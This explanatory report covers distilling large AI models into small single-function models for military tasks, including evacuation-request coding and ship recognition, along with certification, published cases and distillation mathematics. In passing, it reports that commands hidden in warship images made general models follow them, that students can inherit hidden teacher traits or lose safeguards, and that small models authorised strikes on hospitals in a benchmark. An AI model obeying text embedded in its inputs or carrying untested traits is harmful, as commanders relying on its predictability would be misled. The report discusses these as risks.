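# Distilling general AI models into small single-purpose models for bounded military functions

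## What distillation, bounded functions and certification are

Distillation is a machine-learning method in which a small model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. It interests armed forces because the strongest general AI models need data-centre hardware, while drones, vehicles and field laptops have little memory and often no network connection. *Optimizing LLMs for Resource-Constrained Environments* (Girija, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needs of DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, at 1.34 terabytes. Phones and other small devices typically have 1 to 4 gigabytes, according to *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues, 2026). A student that does one job may also be easier to test and approve than a general model that accepts any request. This is much harder to establish than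 the hardware saving, which is easy to demonstrate, because it depends on how exactly someone can write down the job and on how much else the student learns from its teacher.

### What a model puts out

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and turns them into other numbers by multiplying and adding through many layers, using stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs for a set of examples come close to the desired ones. Nobody writes the rule that connects input to output, so the design of such a model determines how it learns but not what it will learn, as Khlaaf (2023) points out to safety engineers in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*.

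A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes by computing a score for each class. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one. A language model does the same with a much longer list of classes, the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words and fragments of words. For any text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is", after which nearly all the probability goes to "Paris", but a model might assign 5% to "Lyon", 2% to "Marseille" and almost nothing to "banana".

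### Teacher and student

Suppose a delivery firm wants its drivers' phones to read handwritten digits on parcels without sending the photographs anywhere. It owns a large, accurate network that does not fit on a phone. It could pay people to label many thousands of images and train a small network on those. Or it could use distillation, which means running the large network over the images and training the small one on its answers. For an untidy 4, the large network might give 85% to "4", 14% to "9" and almost nothing to "0". The single answer "4" is a hard label, and the full list of percentages is a soft label. The small network can learn more from the soft label, because it also shows that this 4 resembles a 9.

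Papers use the term "hard label" slightly differently. *Federated Lightweight Intrusion Detection in Drone Swarms with Knowledge Distillation* (2026), which applies the method to a small detector of network attacks, uses the term only for the correct answers in the data set, and trains its student on these together with the teacher's soft labels. When a teacher writes text, the hard label is the text itself. *Compression Through a Context Lens* (2026) describes such an experiment with language models for Arabic law. The researchers had the teacher answer the questions in a training set, and withheld the source passage from the multiple-choice questions so that the answers would reflect what the teacher had retained. They then trained each student on the question-answer pairs. The teacher and student do not need to share a vocabulary, so they can come from different model families. The student's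 developer also does not need to see the teacher's probabilities, so a text interface to the teacher is enough.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates, as a rule of thumb, that an 8-billion-weight student of a 70-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes instead of 140, runs ten times as fast, and keeps 80 to 85% of the quality.

### Other ways to adapt or shrink a model

Fine-tuning on human data trains an existing model further on examples that people wrote or labelled for the purpose. It changes what the model does but not its size. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that takes less computing power, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Distillation often uses the same methods. The Arabic legal student models went through ordinary fine-tuning, which counted as distillation because a teacher model had written the answers.

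Pruning removes parts of a trained network that contribute little to its output, which can be single weights, neurons or entire layers. Girija and colleagues cite early work that reduced the number of weights in two image classifiers to a ninth and a thirteenth of the original with no loss of accuracy. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely, for instance as one of 256 possible values (8 bits) or one of 16 (4 bits). Maliakkal and colleagues put the size of a model with seven billion weights at about 13 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 7 at 8 bits and 4 at 4 bits.

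Pruning can be more efficient than distillation. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) took a network that recognised all ten handwritten digits and made smaller networks that recognised only the even digits, requiring 97% accuracy. At a given network size, pruning reached that accuracy with fewer training examples than distillation, and only pruning reliably reached it with fewer than 25 neurons.

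In practice engineers combine the methods. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish language model made by pruning a larger model and then repairing the damage by distillation. The original model was the teacher, and the student started from the weights that survived pruning. It trained only on the teacher's probabilities, without reference answers. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the order of the steps matters, since each step can change which functions the network can compute. An approval authority therefore needs test results for the final file, after the last compression step, and cannot assume that results from an earlier version carry over.

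The methods also differ in how the small model is connected to the large one. A pruned model keeps some of the large model's weights, and a quantized model keeps the weights at lower precision. A distilled student may share no weights with its teacher, in which case the training data are their only link.

### Bounded functions and operating domains

A bounded function is a task with a written description of its permitted inputs, permitted outputs and conditions of use. "Answer the staff officer's questions" does not qualify. "Given a daylight image from this camera, output *drone*, *bird* or *other*" comes closer, but it doesn't specify rain or distance. The conditions of use make up the operating domain, which engineers usually call the "operational design domain", a term from car automation. The system has to work under these conditions, and its test results apply only to them. Khlaaf gives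 the example of a self-driving system whose safety on a highway in clear weather does not justify releasing it on city streets or in a storm.

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gives such a description for a learned detector of intruding drones. Its developers started from scenarios supplied by experts in the field. Each scenario lists the environmental conditions, the moving objects (drones, birds, others), the fixed scenery, and the attributes of each element, such as the type of drone or the position of the sun. They defined the domain for the whole system first, then refined it for the learned component.

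Khlaaf argued that nobody can assess the risk of a general model without an operating domain, because it has too many possible applications, each with its own risks. She compared this with aviation, where an authority approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and has no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. By this argument, a bounded student is at least a suitable kind of system to submit for certification, but so is a general model that a force uses for only one task. The argument supports bounded functions, but it supports distillation in particular only if the student can actually do less than its teacher.

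*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) states that engineers mostly use machine learning where they cannot fully specify the conditions. If someone could define, pixel by pixel, what counts as a bird, an ordinary program would be enough. The description of a camera function can therefore be exact about outputs but only approximate about inputs, and using a smaller network does not make the description of inputs more exact.

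### Testing, proof and approval

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and counting the errors. If the parcel firm's digit reader makes 130 mistakes on 10,000 images, its estimated error rate on similar images is about 1.3%. This doesn't guarantee that it will read any particular image correctly.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. For example, if every pixel in an image of the digit 4 can vary by up to 1% of its brightness range, there are far too many possible images to test individually, but a proof can establish that none of them changes the network's answer. The proof covers only the images in that set. Its value also depends on choosing the right condition. If the network misclassifies the original image, proving that its answer never changes only shows that it misclassifies all the altered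 images too.

Certification is an authority's finding, based on recorded evidence, that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. The evidence can include tests, proofs, and records of design and data. Tests cannot determine which errors to tolerate and at what rate, so the authority still has to decide this itself.

Khlaaf makes two distinctions that matter especially for student models. The first is between doing the job and being safe. An automated car has a functional requirement to take the correct lane for a turn, and a separate safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake or swerve hard. A student's fidelity, meaning how often it gives the same output as its teacher, is at best evidence of how well it does the job. If the teacher mistakes ambulances for trucks, a faithful student will too. The second distinction is between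 hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, and software, whose failures are systematic and come from the design. A thousand drones running the same student would share all its errors, so a second drone is not a backup for the first in the way a second engine is.

She also held that software engineers' methods of testing and formal verification do not transfer to learned models, and that equivalents were missing or unfinished. She made this claim in March 2023 about learned models of every size. Proof methods for neural networks do exist, and since size is one of the main obstacles to using them, a small student model should be among the easier cases.

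### The claim and two doubts about it

Michaud and colleagues list the benefits that people hope narrow models will have: fewer dangerous capabilities, internal workings that are easier to understand, and properties that are easier to verify. The case for a distilled student rests largely on there being fewer things to check. Its written domain limits the inputs, so testers can sample each condition in it, whereas a general model may receive any text. If the student sorts inputs into three classes, there are only six ways to mistake one class for another, and testers can rate how serious each mistake is. A language model that writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can produce 10<sup>500</sup> different texts. Because the student has fewer weights, a proof about it has to cover fewer calculations. The file on the drone also stays the same as the one that testers examined, while a provider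 can change a model that it serves over a network. Maliakkal and colleagues count learning from local use among the advantages of on-device models, but a force would have to forgo it to keep its test results valid. If all of this holds, testers can learn more about the student than about the teacher on the same budget.

A student model may be less narrow than its task. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two unrelated families of puzzles about strings of bits, then removed as many neurons as they could while keeping the skill for one family. With a little retraining, the cut-down network could often recover some of the other skill. The two skills were more entangled from some random starting points than from others. In these networks, a training penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero did remove the unwanted skill. The researchers also cut down a language model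 for Python code. Removing parts at random worked about as well after retraining as removing the parts that had scored lowest for Python, which suggests that the model had no separate Python region to keep.

This is evidence about pruning. A student that starts from random weights and sees only narrow data has no other skills to retain, and Michaud and colleagues did not test their digit and Python models outside the chosen task. But a student for text work usually starts as a pretrained language model with general abilities, and distillation is not designed to remove them. The output format can also limit what a student does. A classifier with three classes cannot write a sentence, whatever its weights contain. But a language model trained to answer only "drone", "bird" or "other" still computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and only its training makes the other tokens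 unlikely.

Training a model only on the narrow task does not always work either. On the same kind of puzzle, 27 of 40 networks learned a hard combination when the training data also included its simple components. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combination learned it within two billion examples. Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived, but the result suggests why developers may need to start from a broadly trained model to get a narrow skill.

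The other doubt concerns traits, which are lasting tendencies of a model such as a preference or a readiness to give harmful answers. A student learns from whatever its teacher outputs, including habits and errors. Soft labels are attractive because they contain more than the answers. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* credits them with preserving the teacher's calibration, which is how well its probabilities match how often it is right. The same extra information might also include things that nobody asked for. Experimenters have found students that acquired a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it, an effect they call subliminal learning. Tests inside the operating domain are unlikely to catch such a trait, because the written function gives testers no reason to look for it.

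### Why it matters for the control of force

Many military uses of a student would involve no weapon. Where one does, the law places its duties on people. A group of government experts (GGE) has negotiated under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and engage targets without human intervention. Its draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025) would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. The draft provides for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, which amount to an operating domain in legal language. It would also have states ensure that real-time machine learning cannot significantly change the mission parameters without human intervention, and it does not allow responsibility to pass to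 machines.

None of this is binding yet. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the UN's transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November the convention's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

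Defence ministries have adopted similar ideas as policy. NATO's principles call for "explicit, well-defined use cases" and for testing and assurance within them, which suits a student model with a bounded function. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is based on meaningful human control. It treats compliance as a matter of how a system does its task, regardless of what the task is, so a narrow function alone would not make a model compliant.

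Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. A commander who answers for the strike must therefore rely on earlier knowledge of what the system treats as a target, how often it errs, and in which conditions that error rate stops applying. If the student has abilities outside its description, or a trait that no one tested for, that knowledge is wrong, and the commander cannot find this out at the moment of use. Nobody in the negotiations demands perfect foresight. In another UN transcript, a delegation asks that a weapon be "sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable" to inform human judgement, but the phrase does not specify how much evidence would be adequate.

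## Choosing a military function narrow enough to specify

How much a commander can know in advance about a student model depends first on the job its developers choose for it. Some jobs have a short list of correct outputs, and soldiers can learn to phrase the inputs in a standard way. Other jobs have an equally short list, but their inputs depend partly on the weather and the enemy. Published military work includes models for both kinds of job, as well as small models that are not narrow.

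### What Chinese military researchers have distilled

Much of the public evidence comes from China. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. The review drew partly on work by Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, who analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters found about two dozen further cases with military links.

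Two of the cases in the full Reuters text, which NDTV carries, involve image models. In a 2024 paper, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, part of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), used distillation to shrink an image-processing model for drones. The drones could then analyse live video and support navigation and targeting decisions with communications cut. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated maritime operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Reuters doesn't name the teacher model in either case. It may have been a larger detector with the same single job. *Survey on knowledge distillation in object detection* (Wang, Li and Pan, 2026) describes the method this way. These cases show military demand for small models, but not necessarily the distillation of a general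 one.

The code summarization case does use a general model as the teacher. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941 wanted software that describes a piece of source code in about a sentence, without sending the code to an outside company (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation*). They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write example summaries and trained an open-source model with 350 million weights on them. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, quotes their finding of no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. Reuters reported that the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military code, but the training examples were more likely ordinary code, because the paper's abstract mentions no military code and sending any to OpenAI would have defeated the purpose. Summarizing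 code isn't a specifically military function either. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) describes an earlier study that distilled GPT-3.5 for the same task.

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a text classifier. They proposed using the classifier for social media monitoring and content moderation, which are closer to policing than to war. In Cheung's review, the note for this case cites a different paper, on attacks against military command systems. The title that fits this case appears in the note to a claim about watermarks.

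A paper shows that researchers built something that worked in their own tests, and a patent shows that someone claimed an invention, but neither shows that a military unit uses the model. The published record may also understate current work, because Cheung puts the delay between research and publication at one to two years. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, offers evidence somewhat closer to use. It reports that a PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system powered by DeepSeek. But that case involves an adopted general model, so it isn't evidence about whether units use student models with one function.

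### Small American models that remain general

EdgeRunner AI, a US company founded by veterans, makes models that run on a soldier's laptop. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them. Everyone who wrote the paper works for the company, so it is a vendor's account of its own product. The team started from gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 20 billion weights that OpenAI released for anyone to download, and trained it further on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. To produce the records, one language model summarised each document, another used the summary to write questions and answers about each part, and a third passed, corrected or discarded the results. This is distillation in the broad sense, since language models wrote the training text, although the facts came from the documents.

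The company tested the resulting model, EdgeRunner 20B, on four sets of questions with reference answers. A former Army cyber expert wrote 142 questions on cyber operations from scratch. The company's automated pipeline produced the other three sets, with 180 questions on combat arms (mainly infantry), 446 for combat medics and 5,000 on general military knowledge, and three Army officers vetted them. Another language model graded the answers. FitzGerald and colleagues compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5, then among the strongest general models, at three settings for how long each model reasons before answering. The difference was statistically significant in five of the twelve comparisons, with EdgeRunner 20B scoring higher in three and GPT-5 in two.

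The paper counts those seven as ties and claims parity, but several of the test sets are too small to support this. On the cyber questions at the medium setting, EdgeRunner 20B's estimated error rate was 39% higher than GPT-5's, with a standard error of 56 percentage points, so it could be much worse than GPT-5 or better. On the medic questions at the highest setting, GPT-5 did clearly better. The company keeps the questions secret for national security reasons, though US military personnel can ask to audit them. It also publishes only relative error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether "39% higher" means 14 errors in a thousand instead of 10, or 280 instead of 200.

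The developers' effort to keep the model general matters more for certification. They ran six public tests of science, mathematics, instruction-following and similar skills, and treated any drop from the original model's scores as a regression to avoid. They found only one significant drop in 18 comparisons. This helps a soldier who wants a versatile assistant, but a tester still has to test a model that accepts any request.

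The Army version is similar. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* carries the company's August 2026 announcement of EdgeRunner-Camo, which was developed with the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center and trained partly on material from CamoGPT, the Army's own chat service. The U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* quotes a CamoGPT engineer who wanted an Army-specific model because it would recognise acronyms and give advice based on doctrine. His team hosted published models rather than training its own. The company claims that EdgeRunner-Camo reduces errors by up to 37% on six new Army benchmarks. That figure is only the best of the six results, and the announcement doesn't name the model used for comparison.

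The Army also wants more specialised models. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes plans for models that the Army can tailor to particular missions and that developers and soldiers can fine-tune in the field. In exercises, the 4th Infantry Division trained models to review sensor data and nominate targets, and a commander then decided whether to fire. This task is much closer to a single function, although Heininger doesn't report whether the models were distilled.

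Some evidence suggests that small models are poorly suited to broad functions. On one of the two main measures in *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decision-making, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92%, while two small models meant for local devices scored 38.5% and 35%. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning their protected status. Nobody had trained them for the task, so a small model distilled for it could still do well. But the result suggests that a developer whose model must fit in limited memory should choose a function that needs less judgement.

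### What the description has to settle

A usable description of a function covers five points.

1. **Permitted inputs.** Who or what produces them, in which format, and within which limits of language, length or sensor.
2. **Permitted outputs.** Either a complete list or a format that a program can check, with an output for cases the student can't decide.
3. **Conditions of use.** The surroundings, the users, the equipment, and what a person does with the output.
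4. **The cost of each kind of error.** Which mistakes matter most, and how many of the lesser ones the users would accept to avoid one of the worst.
5. **Inputs outside the domain.** What detects them, and what happens next.

The outputs are a good place to start, because they quickly show whether the function is bounded. Although the PLA unit's code summariser has a narrow subject, its output is a free-form sentence. A program can check the sentence's length, but a person has to judge whether it is true. The social media classifier has a wider subject and is easier to score, because each output is one of a fixed set of labels.

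Developers have to decide how serious each kind of error is before training, because this determines what they should optimise. If they weight all errors equally, training will favour a model that makes one disastrous error over one that makes two trivial ones.

### A worked example: the evacuation request

US and NATO forces use a nine-line message to request the evacuation of casualties. To keep the message short, the sender gives a line number and a code instead of a description. Joint Base Langley-Eustis' *9 Line Medical Evacuation Request*, an official card, lists what each line contains. Lines 1 and 2 give the location and the radio details. Line 3 gives the number of patients at each of five levels of urgency, from "urgent" to "convenience". Line 4 has four codes for special equipment: none, hoist, extraction equipment or ventilator. Line 5 counts stretcher patients and walking patients.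 Line 7 has five codes for how the unit will mark the pickup site, and line 8 has five for the patients' nationality and status.

The remaining lines, 6 and 9, differ between wartime and peacetime. In wartime, line 6 describes the security of the site with one of four codes, from no enemy troops to "armed escort required", and line 9 reports nuclear, biological or chemical contamination. In peacetime, line 6 describes the wounds and line 9 the terrain, both in free text.

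Suppose a soldier types, "Two hurt by the bridge, one bad and can't walk, green smoke, haven't seen anyone for an hour." The student model has to turn this into codes. If lines 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 take one code each, there are 5 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 2,000 possible outputs, so a program can list them all and reject anything else.

In practice, Tactical Combat Casualty Care's *9-Line MEDEVAC and MIST Preparation* (2020), a US training card, lets the sender combine several levels of urgency in line 3. If one request can cover up to four patients, with any split by urgency and between stretcher and walking, and any combination of the three pieces of equipment, the total rises to 436,000. A program can still check every entry in this finite list for consistency, for instance that lines 3 and 5 add up to the same number of patients. But a frightened soldier might phrase the request in an unlimited number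 of ways, so the wording will determine how much testing the student needs.

Editions of the form differ. JSOM's *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025) adds "Other (specify)" to line 4, a count of escorts to line 5, and a sixth code, for a child, to line 8. "Other (specify)" is the most awkward addition because it lets free text back into the output. The developers have to name one edition and decide whether to drop that entry or pass the soldier's own words through unchanged.

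**Coding or triage.** "One bad" could mean "urgent" or "urgent-surgical", and only someone with medical knowledge can choose. Inferring urgency from a description of wounds is triage. Coding only what the sender has stated is clerical work, which is much easier to specify. For this narrower task, the student model needs a "not stated" output for each line, so that the device can ask the soldier for the missing information. This raises the simple count of possible outputs from 2,000 to 5,400. "Not stated" must also remain distinct from "none", since the crew will take "none" in line 4 to mean that they can leave the hoist behind.

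**Inputs and conditions.** The description might permit typed English of up to 100 words, one request per message, in wartime, with the sender confirming the codes on a screen before transmission. Accepting speech would add a second learned component, the speech recogniser. If it transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the student receives a wrong number that looks valid. Lines 1 and 2 are better left to ordinary software, which can take the position from a satellite receiver and the radio details from the unit's settings.

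Allogy, which hosts a NATO version of the form, gives the reason for each line. Line 3 helps commanders decide which evacuation comes first, and line 4 ensures that the crew loads the equipment before take-off. A developer can use these reasons to work out what effect a wrong code would have.

| Line | Mistake | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | "Urgent" becomes "routine" | The patient waits behind less serious cases |
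| 3 | "Routine" becomes "urgent" | An aircraft may go to the wrong patient first |
| 4 | "Hoist" becomes "none" | The crew arrives but can't lift the patient out |
| 6 | "Armed escort required" becomes "no enemy" | The aircraft flies into danger alone |
| 7 | "Smoke" becomes "panels" | The crew looks for the wrong signal |

US Army training has set evacuation limits of 4 hours for "priority" patients and 24 for "routine" ones, so coding a priority patient as routine can delay evacuation by most of a day. Overrating patients also does harm. *Medical Evacuation Requests*, a training text, describes it as a long-standing problem that delays evacuation for those in greatest need. A student model trained on old requests would learn to overrate patients too. Medical staff have to decide how many exaggerated requests they would accept to avoid one underrated patient, because that can't be determined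 from the data.

**Outside the domain.** A program can detect a message that is too long or in the wrong alphabet. A request for ammunition, or for two evacuations in one message, is harder to detect, so the student needs an output for "not a single evacuation request". In all these cases the device can show the soldier a blank form. It can also send the original words with the codes every time, so the dispatcher can notice a mismatch.

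### Recognising ships from a drone

A ship recogniser can have an even shorter output list, such as *warship*, *cargo ship*, *fishing boat*, *other* and *cannot tell*. Its inputs are much harder to describe. Liu and Chen, who designed a detector for ships and other objects at sea, had to deal with interference from the surroundings, objects of very different sizes and shapes, and changing imaging conditions. A developer can set numerical limits for some of this, such as a minimum visibility or a maximum distance, but not for a deck full of containers that hides a ship's outline, or a class of ship that enters service after training ends.

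The same problem occurs with underwater sound. In *航行工况失配条件下的深度神经网络水声目标识别方法*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied how to recognize ships from the noise they make. Even in the same waters, a ship sounds different when its running conditions change, and recognition gets much worse if those conditions don't match the training data. They propose distillation as part of a remedy. A description that listed only ship types and sea areas would leave out the running conditions.

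Evacuation requests and images of ships can both vary without limit, but the force controls who writes the requests. It can train soldiers to use standard words, and the soldier who wrote a request can correct the codes on the spot. An enemy controls how its own ships look, and gains from painting them, covering them or building decoys. The drone also can't ask a ship's crew to confirm its label, so when it labels a distant shape as a warship, the operator may never learn whether that was right.

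A developer can narrow the function further. "Report any vessel longer than 50 metres, in daylight, in this strait" requires no judgement about whose ship it is, and leaves identification to a person with other sources of information. Errors also do less harm, since a false report takes up someone's attention but doesn't by itself mark anyone as a target. But this student does much less than the systems in the Chinese papers, which their developers intended for targeting. The functions that are easiest to specify tend to be further from the decision to use force.

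### When distillation is the right choice

Ordinary software is better when someone can write down the rule. A touch-screen form with a menu for each line would produce the same evacuation codes as the student model, and engineers already know how to test it. A student is worth considering only for soldiers who can't use the form, for instance because their hands are on a wound and they can only talk. No one can write down a rule of this kind for recognising ships.

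Training on human labels makes sense if people can label enough examples, or if the teacher model is poor at the task. Where labels are plentiful, a teacher may add little. *An Approach to Multi-AAV Ship Detection Based on Mobile Edge Computing* (2025) compares small ship detectors with and without distillation on two image datasets. Distillation improved the detection score by 1.2% on one and 1.1% on the other. The gain may be worthwhile, but a developer has to weigh it against the risk that the student copies the teacher's errors.

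The two methods work well together when labels are scarce. *Context-aware Code Summary Generation* (2024) describes another code summariser with 350 million weights. Its developers had only a few dozen good examples written by human programmers. They first distilled a larger model into a reasonable student, then trained that student on the human examples, freezing some of its weights to keep it from memorising the examples. Developers could train the evacuation student the same way, using the teacher for varied wording and medics for the difficult cases.

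A force can also keep the large model and restrict its outputs. Before the model generates each token, software can set the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, so the model can produce only valid codes. The teacher then has the same 2,000 possible outputs as the student, so a developer doesn't need distillation to get a short output list. If a command post's server can run a downloaded teacher, the force also gets secrecy and a model file that doesn't change.

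Another option is to use a small general model, which avoids the work of distilling a student. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a system that assigns drones and ground robots to guard a simulated checkpoint. The researchers tried four general models, with about 2 to 8 billion weights each, on a workstation without a graphics processor. A second language model checked the decisions, but this checker is also a learned component that someone has to specify and test.

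Restricting a general model's outputs doesn't change how it processes its inputs. Cheung describes an experiment at Nanjing University of Science and Technology in which researchers hid written commands in images of tanks and warships. GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly followed the commands. If a teacher can answer only *warship* or *fishing boat*, hidden text might still determine which answer it gives. A small student detector trained from scratch on images can't follow written commands because it has never learned language, although altered pixels can mislead it in other ways. A student that starts as a pretrained language model may lack this protection.

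The choice of function can also depend on whether the force has the right to use the teacher model. According to Cheung, OpenAI's terms forbid national-security uses without its approval, and prohibit using its models' outputs to develop competing models. A force that wants to distil therefore needs either the provider's permission or a teacher whose licence allows it. Anthropic also told Reuters that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards.

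Distillation is the best choice when no one can write rules for the task, human labels are too few, the teacher does the task well, and the teacher is too large to run where it's needed. Coding spoken evacuation requests on a medic's handheld device could meet all four conditions, but developers can't assume that the teacher does this task well. EdgeRunner's own tests suggest that models differ on medical questions, and a general model that can describe the nine-line format may still be unable to code a panicked message correctly. Before training, medics would have to code a set of realistic messages by hand and compare the teacher's answers with their own.

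## Training the student on the teacher's outputs

Once medics have confirmed that a teacher codes evacuation messages well enough, developers can use it to produce training data. They collect inputs, have the teacher answer them, discard the bad answers, and train the student on the rest until it stops improving. Methods differ in what the student learns from each answer and how much access to the teacher developers need.

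### The steps in order

The inputs should come from the operating domain. For the evacuation student, the best ones are messages that soldiers typed during exercises, with the misspellings and omissions that stress causes. If there are too few, the teacher can write more.

Sharma, Pau and Cano describe a tool that works this way in *Device-Aware Distillation of Small Language Models for Efficient Edge Intelligence*. The user describes a task in ordinary language and chooses a device. A large model in a data centre writes a balanced set of examples, and the tool fine-tunes a small model on them and then quantizes it. They tested it on healthcare fraud, with Kimi K2.6 as the teacher and TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, as the student. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, the student's accuracy rose from 62% to 95%, compared with the teacher's 97%. They don't report how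 many cases they tested or how many were fraudulent. If fraud was rare, a model that never flagged it could also score well. Messages written by a teacher model may also be tidier than a real soldier's, so a force would still need real messages, at least for testing.

The developers then run the teacher on every input with fixed instructions and store the answers. A program can reject any answer with an invalid code or inconsistent patient numbers, but it can't detect that "priority" should have been "urgent", so medics have to check a sample for such errors. Dropping the rejected messages would skew the training set, because the teacher is likely to fail most often on the hard ones and the student would then train on few of them. Having medics code the rejected messages takes more work but keeps the hard cases.

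During training, the developers regularly test the student on held-out messages and stop when the score levels off. Medics should supply the correct answers for these messages. If the teacher supplied them, the score would only measure how closely the student matches the teacher. The developers also use this score to choose between versions of the student, so the chosen version's score is slightly too high, and the final test needs a separate set of messages.

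### Soft labels and temperature

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and standard form. It built on work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had trained small models to match the raw scores of large ones.

Suppose the teacher for a ship recogniser gives an image a score of 4 for *cargo ship*, 2 for *warship* and 0 for *fishing boat*. Hinton and colleagues added a temperature, *T*, to the softmax:

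*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*v<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*v<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the teacher's score for class *i*, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the resulting probability, exp(*x*) means *e* to the power of *x*, and the sum runs over all classes. At the ordinary setting of *T* = 1, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (which add up to 1.01 because of rounding). At *T* = 2, they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order stays the same, but the probability of *fishing boat*, before rounding, grows more than fivefold.

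A good teacher often gives almost all the probability to one answer, so its smaller probabilities have almost no effect on training. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 that gets a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another 2 gets the reverse. The ratio shows which digit each 2 resembles more, but both probabilities are too close to zero for the student to learn from them until a higher temperature makes them larger.

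The student has its own scores, *z<sub>i</sub>*, from which the same formula gives its probabilities, *q<sub>i</sub>*. If the correct labels are known, training minimises a weighted sum, here in the notation of Girija and colleagues:

Loss = *α* · [−Σ *y<sub>i</sub>* log *q<sub>i</sub>*(1)] + (1 − *α*) · *T*² · [−Σ *p<sub>i</sub>*(*T*) log *q<sub>i</sub>*(*T*)]

The number in brackets after *p* or *q* is the temperature. *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the correct labels. The first bracket is smallest when the student gives the correct class a probability of 1, and the second is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the correct labels than on the soft labels. Raising the temperature divides the effect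 of the soft labels by roughly *T*². Multiplying by *T*² offsets this, so developers can try different temperatures while keeping the balance between the two parts roughly the same. After training, the student runs at *T* = 1.

The teacher's smaller probabilities change what the student learns in a single training step. Suppose an untrained student gives each of the three ship classes a probability of one third. Training on only the hard label *cargo ship* raises the score for that class by 0.67 units and lowers the other two by 0.33 each. Training on the teacher's soft label at *T* = 2 raises *cargo ship* by 0.66 and lowers *warship* by 0.18 and *fishing boat* by 0.49. The student still learns that this is a cargo ship, but also that it looks more like a warship than a fishing boat.

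At very high temperatures, the method becomes equivalent to Caruana's. When *T* is large, exp(*x*/*T*) is close to 1 + *x*/*T*. If each model's scores average zero, the difference between the teacher's and the student's probability for a class becomes (*v<sub>i</sub>* − *z<sub>i</sub>*)/(*N* · *T*), where *N* is the number of classes. Training then moves each of the student's scores towards the teacher's, including the very negative ones, which may be mostly noise. A very small student does better when training ignores some of these very negative scores. A digit recogniser with 30 neurons in each of its two hidden layers learned best at temperatures from 2.5 to 4. With 300 or more neurons per layer, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well.

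In the main experiment with digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 when trained on the correct labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft labels at *T* = 20. The small network gained from what the large one had learned from images shifted by up to two pixels, even though none of its own training images were shifted.

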